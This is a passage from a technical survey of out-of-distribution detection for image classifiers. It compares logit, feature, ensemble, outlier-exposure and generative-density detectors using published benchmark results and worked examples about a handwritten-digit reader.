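| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3% | 70.4% | 65.0% | 83.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.5% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 78.3% |
| ViM | 87.0% | 71.4% | 68.2% | 81.9% |

The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC is 10 points below that of softmax confidence with ResNet-50 but 9 points above it with EVA02-L. Energy, which was meant to improve on softmax confidence, has a worse FPR95 with ResNet-50. With EVA02-L, its FPR95 is better but its AUROC is worse.

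These are unusually hard images. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the standard OpenOOD test sets and introduced a new detector, the Vendi Novelty Score. It measures how much an image would add to the diversity of a class. They rescale the feature vectors to length 1 and define the diversity of a set of them as

1 / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the average of ffᵀ over the set. The diversity is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction and 10 if they are spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions. An image's novelty for a class is the increase in the logarithm of the diversity when its features join those of the class. The detector averages this over the most probable classes, weighting each by a power of its softmax probability, and in some settings subtracts a similar term for the whole training set. For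 speed, it keeps only the main direction of each class, so an image counts as novel if its features point away from that direction.

The table gives the average FPR95 for some of the detectors. The ImageNet figures are averages over three networks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 37.0% | 57.4% | 59.6% |
| SCALE | 71.8% | 54.6% | 69.6% |
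| Nearest neighbours | 27.5% | 56.2% | 53.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 28.5% | 53.8% | 45.1% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 26.9% | 52.6% | 39.0% |

The new detector accepted the smallest average share of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and another method did slightly better on CIFAR-100. With ResNet-50, it takes 0.78 milliseconds per photograph, compared with 65 for relative Mahalanobis++. The share it accepted varied widely between test sets. With the ImageNet networks, it accepted 13% of the images in a set of wildlife photographs and 76% of those in the hardest set. With the CIFAR-100 networks, it accepted half of the handwritten digits in MNIST, even though those networks had learned only from colour photographs.

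SCALE, which rescales a network's features before computing the energy, does badly in this table but had the best average rank in another large comparison. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. The choice of network explains part of the difference, since Pasarkar and Dieng also found that SCALE beat their own method with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Tuning may also contribute. Krumpl and colleagues set the detectors' constants using real OOD images, while Pasarkar and Dieng used Gaussian noise, which Mondal and colleagues had found to work poorly for tuning a detector with many constants.

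In Krumpl and colleagues' analysis, the kind of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of detector and training method explained 21%, more than the detector or the training method did alone. They also found that average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, then declined slightly. Some of the techniques that raise accuracy further, such as training on blends of two photographs, narrow the range of the maximum logits and increase their overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

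Krumpl and colleagues also measured how the detectors treat ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong. GRAM uses statistics of the features from many layers:

| AUROC for separating | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified photographs from OOD images | 90.7% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Misclassified photographs from OOD images | 67.7% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
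| Correctly classified from misclassified photographs | 84.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |

Softmax confidence does worse than the other two at new-class detection, mainly because it rejects photographs that are hard for the classifier. This also makes it by far the best of the three at failure detection. GRAM's score doesn't depend on whether the classifier is right, so it is useless for finding errors on familiar images. An evaluator who needs to detect both new classes and classifier errors could run one detector for each.

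### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that no refinement of these scores can solve the underlying problem. A logit score measures whether the classifier is uncertain which listed label to give, and a feature score measures whether the features are unusual. Neither directly measures whether the image comes from another distribution, and training a classifier only on the listed classes does not ensure that either score will indicate this.

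Li and colleagues' clearest example is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images of cats, airplanes and trucks. It classified 95% of images from these classes correctly. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur, ears and legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the network could learn its task without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

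To find out how much information the features contain, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features from both ImageNet and an OOD set, an advantage no real detector has. When the OOD set was ImageNet-OOD, the collection of unlisted classes described earlier, the oracle still made errors on new images from the same two sets. Even with features from the largest network they tested, a DINOv2 model pretrained on a vast collection of internet images, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect.

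The oracle's remaining error is an estimate of the limit for methods that use the features. Li and colleagues call it irreducible for any such method, which is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can miss a curved boundary between the two sets, and earlier layers may contain information that the last one lacks.

The gap between the oracle and the real detectors was often larger and had a different cause. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best for each OOD set. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by over 10 points on average. The features contained useful information, but the detector gave too much weight to irrelevant directions. The best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so choosing them well requires knowing which unfamiliar images to expect.

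Balachandran found the same gap with scanned documents, after correcting the mistake of counting a class used in training as unfamiliar. For four types of document left out of training, the best detector had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A linear model fitted to labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar documents had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.99.

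Li and colleagues' separate argument against logit scores is that many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which rightly lowers a classifier's confidence in any one label. When they compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, logit scores had an AUROC of about 0.6. Confidence can also be too high, as with a set of striped textures on which networks were as confident as on ordinary photographs.

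Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for softmax confidence and over 60% for the maximum logit, the energy and the entropy of the softmax probabilities. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, these detectors therefore accepted most of the unfamiliar ones on average. These averages cover logit scores but not feature scores, so they do not apply to detectors in general.

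Combining output and feature scores did not reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues added a rescaled Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence, which helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets. ViM was similarly inconsistent. The network computes its logits from its features, so if the features of dogs and cats overlap, their logits overlap too.

### Training on unfamiliar images

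A classifier could learn the missing distinctions if its training included unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure does this by adding a second term to the usual loss:

average cross-entropy on training images + α E[−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′)]

where x′ is an image from a set of outliers, K is the number of classes and α sets the weight of the new term. The term is lowest when the network gives an outlier equal probabilities for all the classes. With ten digits, the minimum is log 10, or 2.30, while the letter T in the first table would add 4.56. The method resembles Hein and colleagues' training on noise, but the outliers are usually real images of other things. A related version makes the energy of outliers higher than that of training images instead of flattening the softmax probabilities.

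Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, using a large set of small photographs as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of unfamiliar objects, though it did not help with MNIST digits, which look very different from photographs.

Outlier exposure also made the network less accurate. Li and colleagues tested it under covariate shift, using corrupted CIFAR-10 images and two other collections of photographs of the same kinds of object. Accuracy fell by over 10% across these sets, and it also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Low confidence alone would not change which label comes first, so training the network to give flat outputs on so many photographs presumably also weakened features it needed to recognise blurred or unusual examples of its own classes.

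The experiment shows that this loss of accuracy can be large, but it covers only one network design, one set of outliers and one value of α, so it does not establish the loss's usual size. An evaluator who uses outlier exposure on a digit classifier should measure the classifier's accuracy on blurred and shifted digits before and after.

Another option is to give the classifier an extra output for "none of these" and train it on outliers with that label. The probability of the extra class serves as the OOD score, and the classifier no longer has to assign every input to one of the listed labels. Li and colleagues consider this the most natural solution, but found that it worked only for outliers similar to those in training. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100.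 It correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, since they are more like porcupines.

This test is extreme because it uses only two known classes and two kinds of outlier, and a broader set of outliers would probably cover more cases. However, Lee and Kang saw a similar limit in detectors fitted to several real OOD sets, which improved little or not at all on a new one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise reports that detectors trained on labelled in-distribution and OOD examples tend to do better than others, but need complete and accurate data to work well.

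### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, usually on the same images but from different random starting parameters. Averaging their softmax probabilities gives a combined prediction. The entropy of that prediction, which measures its uncertainty, splits into two parts:

H(average of p) = average of H(p) + disagreement

The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and the second measures how much their predictions differ.

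Suppose that two networks both give an untidy digit a 50% chance of being a 4 and a 50% chance of being a 9. Their average prediction has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, all of which comes from the uncertainty within each network's prediction. If instead one network gives a letter a 100% chance of being a 7 and the other gives it a 100% chance of being a 1, the average prediction is again split evenly between two digits and has the same entropy, but all of it comes from disagreement between the networks. An ensemble can therefore distinguish a familiar but ambiguous digit from some unfamiliar images, which the softmax confidence of a single network cannot do.

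Li and colleagues object that disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. With enough data, the networks should agree, yet unfamiliar images would still exist. To illustrate this, they trained a last layer on fixed features to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and represented the uncertainty about its parameters with a Gaussian distribution, which acts like a large ensemble. As they added training images, the distribution narrowed and detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single network.

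The objection is strongest for a model like this one, which has so few parameters that the data can determine them almost completely. Data constrains whole networks far less. Ten networks that agree on every possible digit could still disagree about letters, since no amount of digit data determines how they classify a B. But they won't necessarily disagree. If all ten learn to recognise a 7 by the bar at the top, they will probably all classify a T as a 7.

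### Larger models and known kinds of outlier

The best answer to Li and colleagues' criticism is that detectors have become much better with better-trained classifiers. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 14 older OOD sets for ImageNet and took the best result on each set. The average FPR95 was 57.1% for ResNet-50 and 21.2% for EVA02-L. On one set of plant photographs, FPR95 fell from 31.4% to 1.2%. Choosing the best detector for each set makes these figures somewhat optimistic for both networks.

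Part of the improvement may come from earlier training on the unfamiliar classes. Before its final training on ImageNet, EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. Li and colleagues found that networks with such pretraining were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, although they were about as accurate on ImageNet as other networks. ImageNet-21k labels don't fully explain the improvement, because DINOv3-7B had an average FPR95 of 27.8% on the 14 sets after learning from a huge set of unlabelled images, with only a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels. A network that learns features for describing images in general has to make distinctions that a classifier of cats, airplanes and trucks can ignore.

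Larger models still have this problem. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best FPR95 was 80.2% with ResNet-50 and about 65% with both EVA02-L and DINOv3-7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters as EVA02-L. The evidence supports Li and colleagues' claim that accuracy on the listed classes does not guarantee that a detector will work on other classes, but not their stronger claim that the whole approach is fundamentally flawed, if that means detectors have little practical use. Unusual features are an indirect sign that an image is unfamiliar, but they are reliable for many kinds of image.

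A detector's performance can depend heavily on the kind of unfamiliar image. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies classifiers trained on images from a single domain. A Mahalanobis detector based on the features of a separate "teacher" network had an FPR95 of 1.09% on images from other domains and 81.21% on unlisted classes from the same domain. A detector with a similar profile would protect a digit reader well against photographs but very poorly against letters on the same forms.

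If the unfamiliar inputs are expected to be letters, the extra class is a sensible choice despite its failure on hamsters and mice. One could collect letters from the same forms and scanners, train the classifier to put them in the extra class, and test it on letters by other writers. The test should also include other symbols that might appear on the forms, such as ticks and currency signs, because success with letters is little evidence that the classifier would reject those.

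## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with models of image density

The detectors described so far rely on a network trained only to tell its listed classes apart. A generative model learns from images without labels, and many such models can compute a density for any image, which papers usually call the image's likelihood. A natural way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to fit such a model to the classifier's training images and reject every input whose density falls below a threshold. This idea dates from at least 1994, but it fails on some test cases that look very easy.

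### Higher density for the wrong images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing, and trained another copy on CIFAR-10's photographs. They then measured the negative log density of several kinds of image in bits per dimension, where each grey or colour value counts as one dimension. A lower figure means a higher density:

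| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | New clothing images | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 1.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random pixels | 8.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST | All-black image | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 15.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey image | 0.59 |

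Each model gave the unfamiliar digits a higher density than it gave new images from its own source. For clothing and MNIST digits, the difference is about 1.125 bits per pixel, or about 882 bits over all 784 pixels. The clothing model therefore gives a typical digit about 10²⁶⁵ times the density of a typical piece of clothing.

The whole range of densities was shifted, so a few odd images can't explain the averages. A PixelCNN (an autoregressive model) and a VAE behaved the same way. Averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing. The gap on CIFAR-10 was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have removed it.

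The effect runs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on MNIST gives clothing a lower density than digits, so a digit reader could use density to reject clothing. Density is less likely to help it reject plain images. The clothing model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, and a model of digits would probably do the same with a blank form. An explanation of the high densities also has to account for why the clothing model does not generate all-black images and the CIFAR-10 model does not generate house numbers.

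Nalisnick and colleagues explain the direction of the effect by how much the images vary. Suppose that familiar and unfamiliar images have the same average image x₀, and that their covariance matrices are Σ and Σ′. Approximating the model's log density by a quadratic around x₀ gives

E′[log p(x)] − E[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr(A(Σ′ − Σ))

where E′ is the average over unfamiliar images, E is the average over familiar ones, and A is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀. Near a peak, log p curves downwards in every direction, so the difference is positive if the unfamiliar images vary less.

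Images of house numbers have average colours close to those of CIFAR-10's photographs, but their colours vary less. Their variances in the three colour channels, added over all pixels, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for the photographs. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the contrast of both sets by moving every pixel towards mid-grey, the densities rose.

The approximation is crude for a deep network but exact for a single Gaussian. A single Gaussian also fails in the same way, so the problem is not specific to neural networks. Wang and colleagues fitted one to the pixels of CIFAR-10. Its density had an AUROC of 0.02 for detecting house numbers, which means the density was almost always higher for a house number than for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

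The distribution of latent vectors also affects the density a model gives to unfamiliar inputs. Flows and VAEs usually draw these vectors from a single Gaussian, so a model of two separate groups, such as trousers and sneakers, leaves some density in the gap between them. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trained models on those two classes and gave each class its own peak in latent space. The negative log density of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680 with Glow and from 1,648 to 2,822 with a VAE. But the gap between classes can't be the whole explanation, because models with a single peak still gave digits a high density after training on trousers alone or sneakers alone.

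### Rejecting density that is too high

The plain grey image at the centre of the 784-dimensional Gaussian has a very high density, but draws almost never land near it. In their later paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that digits have a similar place in a model of clothing. Their test rejects inputs whose density is unusual in either direction. For a batch of M images, it computes

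T = |H + (1/M) Σₘ log p(xₘ)|

where H is the model's entropy, estimated as the average of −log p over the training images. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of M held-out familiar images, compute T for each, and choose the value that 99% of the batches stay below.

The table gives the share of batches that the test rejected with three models of clothing images. The test also rejected between 1% and 5% of batches of real clothing images.

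| Model | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | MNIST digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | Printed letters (notMNIST) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | MNIST digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | Printed letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE | MNIST digits | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE | Printed letters | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Larger batches help because averaging M independent log densities reduces their spread by a factor of √M, while the difference between the two sources stays the same. This works only if the whole batch comes from one source. A single letter among 24 digits shifts the average by only a twenty-fifth of the difference between the letter's log density and a typical digit's. The test could detect that a new scanner has changed the images a digit reader receives, but it is poorly suited to finding one letter on a form.

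Testing images in batches of any size does not help when familiar and unfamiliar images have nearly the same densities, as the letters and clothing did under PixelCNN. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of 150-image batches from CIFAR-100.

Wang and colleagues tried a two-sided test on single images, scoring each image by how far its density was from the median for familiar ones. They also introduced another test based on the same kind of model. It predicts each pixel value from earlier ones and examines the prediction errors. On familiar images the errors should be uncorrelated, like white noise. An unfamiliar image contains structure that the model fails to predict, so its errors tend to be correlated, and the score adds up the squared correlations at several vertical distances. The table gives AUROC for autoregressive models:

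| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Density alone | Two-sided density | White-noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | House numbers | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

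The two-sided test removes the worst failures but is often mediocre. The white-noise test is better in five of the six cases and hardly needs a deep network. Using predictions from a single Gaussian, it distinguished house numbers from each of the three familiar sets with an AUROC of at least 0.95. Wang and colleagues conclude that simple correlations between pixels are often enough to separate the standard pairs of datasets. A high score on these pairs is therefore little evidence that a model recognises what the images show.

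Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which property one measures. Under the standard Gaussian, an image whose 784 pixels all equal 1 is exactly 28 from the origin, so its density is typical. But the average pixel value of a draw has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/28, so this image's average is 28 standard deviations too high. A test based on the average would reject this image and accept the plain grey one at the origin, which the density test rejects.

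### Correcting for simplicity

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) attribute the failure to image complexity. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, one of their experiments started from random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels. Simpler images generally had higher densities.

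They correct for this with an ordinary image compressor. If L(x) is the size of the compressed file in bits per dimension, and log₂ p(x) is also per dimension, the corrected score is

S(x) = log₂ p(x) + L(x)

with higher values for more familiar images. Suppose that a compressor needs 4.5 bits per pixel for a shirt and 2.5 for a digit. With the clothing model's averages from the first table, the shirt scores −2.96 + 4.5 = 1.54 and the digit −1.83 + 2.5 = 0.67. The shirt now ranks as more familiar, because the model describes it much more briefly than the compressor does.

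A compressor that uses L bits for an image in effect gives it a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. The score is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the image's probabilities under two models, one fitted to the familiar images and one meant for images in general.

Ren, Liu and colleagues, in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), use a second generative model in place of the compressor. They train it on distorted copies of the familiar images, so that it learns the background but less of the objects, and use the score

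log p(x) − log p_background(x)

The method came from a pixel-by-pixel analysis of an autoregressive model of clothing images. Background pixels contributed most of an image's log density, and images of digits have a lot of black background. The ratio largely cancels that contribution and depends more on the pixels that make up the object. Clothing had higher ratios than digits, the reverse of the order given by density alone. Ordinary shirts and bags had the highest ratios.

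Neither correction is reliable on every pair of datasets. Wang and colleagues' version of the compressor ratio detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.99 when the familiar images were faces, but only 0.39 when they came from TinyImageNet. Correcting for simplicity can also make detection worse where simplicity was not the problem, as the next subsection shows.

### Combining density with local dimension

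Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how an image can have a high density and still practically never appear among a model's samples. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main component has a share 1 − δ of the probability and standard deviations of σ, σ and ε, so it is shaped like a thin disc. The outlying component has a share δ and standard deviations of ε, σ and ε, so it is shaped like a needle. The densities at their centres are

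main: (1 − δ) / ((2π)^(3/2) σ²ε)

outlying: δ / ((2π)^(3/2) σε²)

With σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the density is about 63 at the centre of the disc (the main component) and 635 at the centre of the needle (the outlying one). The needle's density is about ten times higher, even though only 1% of draws come from it, because it is thin in one more direction than the disc and so has 1/1,000 of the volume.

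Each missing dimension divides the volume by σ/ε. If unfamiliar images varied in 20 fewer directions than familiar ones, with the same σ and ε, their region would be 10⁶⁰ times smaller. A model could then give unfamiliar images 10⁵⁰ times the density of familiar ones and still generate one only about once in 10¹⁰ draws.

This also explains the direction of the effect. A model that gave high density to images with more dimensions than its training data would also give them a large volume, so it would generate them. It does not explain why the model's density is high on digits in particular. Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier findings that flows concentrate on correlations between neighbouring pixels, which digits and clothing may share.

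Their detector accepts an image only if both its density and its local intrinsic dimension are high enough:

1. Compute the model's log density for the image.
2. Estimate the dimension around it. For a flow, count the directions in latent space along which a small step changes the image by more than a cut-off. For a diffusion model, use the score vectors near the image, much as Kiani and colleagues did for MNIST.
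3. Reject the image if either number is below its threshold.

The cut-off in step 2 needs no unfamiliar images, because they choose it to match estimates from local principal component analysis of the training data. The table gives AUROC for four detectors that use a flow and two that use a diffusion model:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Flow density | Complexity correction | Background ratio | Density and dimension | Diffusion density | Diffusion density and dimension |
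|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| MNIST | Omniglot characters | 0.796 | 0.852 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Clothing | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Clothing | Omniglot characters | 0.085 | 0.935 | 0.639 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
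| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Density and dimension together repair most of the failures without spoiling the cases where density already worked. The two corrections do much worse than plain density when house numbers are the familiar images. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that earlier papers had missed this because they left out such pairs as too easy. (Ren and colleagues designed their ratio for an autoregressive model, so its results with a flow may understate it.)

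The comparison favours the method with two thresholds, because Kamkari and colleagues computed its AUROC by trying many pairs of thresholds and keeping the best detection rate at each rate of false alarms. Someone who has only familiar images can't make that choice, and would have to fix the balance between the two thresholds in advance. The result for faces is also weak with either model. A normalized autoencoder, which is built specially for detection and sacrifices some image quality, reached 0.887 on faces.

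The dimensions are uncertain, as the wide range of estimates for MNIST showed. Kamkari and colleagues found that their estimates for diffusion models differed greatly from those of established methods. However, a detector only needs the estimates to rank images correctly.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a model that captured image density perfectly could fail to detect unusual images. In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, Le Lan and Dinh assume that rewriting an image in another format, without losing information, shouldn't change whether it counts as unusual. But rewriting does change density. By the change-of-variables formula that normalizing flows use, density falls where the new format spreads images apart and rises where it pushes them together.

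For example, replacing every pixel value v between 0 and 1 with v² divides the density of each pixel by 2v, which doubles it at v = 0.25 and reduces it by a third at v = 0.75. Over 784 pixels, an image with every pixel at 0.25 gains a factor of 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, relative to one with every pixel at 0.75. That is larger than the factor of 10²⁶⁵ between digits and clothing, even though the replacement preserves all the information in each image.

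Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of images by density. One such change gives all images the same density, which makes them all perfectly typical. Another swaps the densities of two chosen images without changing the overall distribution. Turning images into latent vectors with a standard Gaussian distribution therefore doesn't solve the problem.

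They also give an example with ordinary colour values. Nearly all pixels in a picture are shades of black spread over a cube with sides of 10 units. About one in 1,000 is white and lies in a cube with sides of 1 unit, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey in another cube of that size. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but they have the same density as the black ones, about 0.001, because the black shades fill 1,000 times the volume. Density and typicality both pick out only the dark grey as unusual.

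The proofs allow contorted changes of coordinates that nobody would use. They also cover continuous values, whereas a digital image has a finite number of grey levels, and renaming those levels does not change any image's probability. The objection still matters in practice because pixel values already depend on choices about cameras, brightness curves and resizing, and nobody made those choices with detection in mind.

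Kamkari and colleagues reply that photographs and house numbers probably don't overlap. The true density of house numbers would then be zero in any coordinates, and a model that gives them a high density would be wrong. Le Lan and Dinh had already considered this possibility and pointed out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data gives every image a nonzero density. Both points can be true, because the disagreement is about an ideal density, while a detector uses a fitted one.

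A ratio of two densities avoids the coordinate problem because a change of coordinates divides both by the same determinant, which cancels. But using a ratio requires choosing the second distribution. Plain density can be read as a ratio to a uniform distribution over all pixel grids. Nearly all draws from that distribution are static, which is the unfamiliar input that the models in the first table rejected most clearly.

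### What the density of familiar images leaves out

Li and colleagues put the same point in terms of probability. If a share π of inputs are unfamiliar and have density p_out, Bayes' rule gives

P(unfamiliar | x) = π p_out(x) / (π p_out(x) + (1 − π) p(x))

A model of the familiar images gives only p(x), the density of an input x under the familiar distribution. In one example, familiar values come from a normal distribution centred at 0 and unfamiliar values from one centred at 2, both with variance 1. The values −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar distribution. But the density at −2 is about 400 times as high under the familiar distribution as under the unfamiliar one, while the density at 2 is about 7 times as high under the unfamiliar distribution.

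A detector that uses the exact familiar density has an AUROC of about 0.86 here. A detector can do better with a wrong model, such as a normal distribution centred far to the left of 0. This model's density falls from left to right across all the data, so the detector ranks smaller values as more familiar. That ranking has an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible, even though the model fits the familiar data very poorly.

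The wrong model is the better detector here only because the unfamiliar values happen to lie on the right. If they lay at −2, it would do far worse than the exact model. The example shows that a better density model need not be a better detector, but it doesn't show how to choose a useful wrong model in advance.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict with real images. They fitted a Gaussian for each ImageNet class to the features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. As they did so, the model's fit to new ImageNet images worsened, but its AUROC for detecting the unlisted classes in ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. They also trained flows of different sizes on faces. As the fit to faces improved, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs eventually fell.

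One reason is that density depends on distinctions that are irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each breed of dog is 100 times rarer than each breed of cat. A model that captures breeds will assign a lower density to almost any dog than to any cat, although both are familiar. A model of just the categories "dog" and "cat" would be more useful for detecting other animals. Someone has to decide which distinctions matter, because that can't be determined from the training images alone.

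### Detectors that use denoising

Many recent detectors use a diffusion model without computing a density. They add noise to an input, use the model to remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. A model trained on digits might turn a very noisy B into an 8, and that difference would mark the B as unfamiliar. With little noise, though, the model may return the B almost unchanged, because removing light noise depends little on what the image shows.

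In Kamkari and colleagues' comparison, a detector of this kind had an AUROC of 0.970 for detecting digits with a model trained on clothing images, and 0.876 for detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10. Overall, it did about as well as using density and dimension together. It measured the difference with a separate network trained to judge visual similarity, so its results depend on that network as well as the diffusion model.

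Li and colleagues tested a much larger model, the Diffusion Transformer, trained on ImageNet photographs. They scored images by the model's training loss, which is closely related to its denoising error. The detector did reasonably well on iNaturalist's wildlife photographs but failed badly on a set of textures. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately even though it hadn't trained on that set, presumably because photographs contain so many textures.

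*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) found that rectified flows, which are related to diffusion models, also give simpler images a higher density. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reports that using the error after a single denoising step to detect anomalies matched or beat five older detectors on three standard anomaly datasets. Those datasets do not consist of images, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on images of letters and digits.

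In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) acknowledge that a diffusion model may reconstruct unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, or better. They combine reconstruction error with a second score, based on how sensitive the denoising network's internal features are, which remains informative when the reconstruction error is misleading. The combination needs no extra training and raised the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest earlier methods, with the best results on near-OOD sets and large images. Other new detectors also rely less on pixels. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for instance, fits diffusion models to the features of several networks. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' argument about irrelevant distinctions, since good features leave many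 of them out. However, the choice of features then determines which unfamiliar images the detector can find.

For a digit reader, a density model is an easy way to reject static and clothing, and a limit on high density or low dimension should also catch blank pages. Letters from the same forms are harder to reject. They are about as complex as digits and probably vary in a similar number of directions, so neither correction is likely to help much. The diffusion model's perfect score on Omniglot characters is encouraging but may partly reflect style, because people drew those characters on a computer rather than on paper. An evaluator would need to test the detector on handwritten letters prepared the same way as the digits, and compare it with a classifier that has an extra class for letters.
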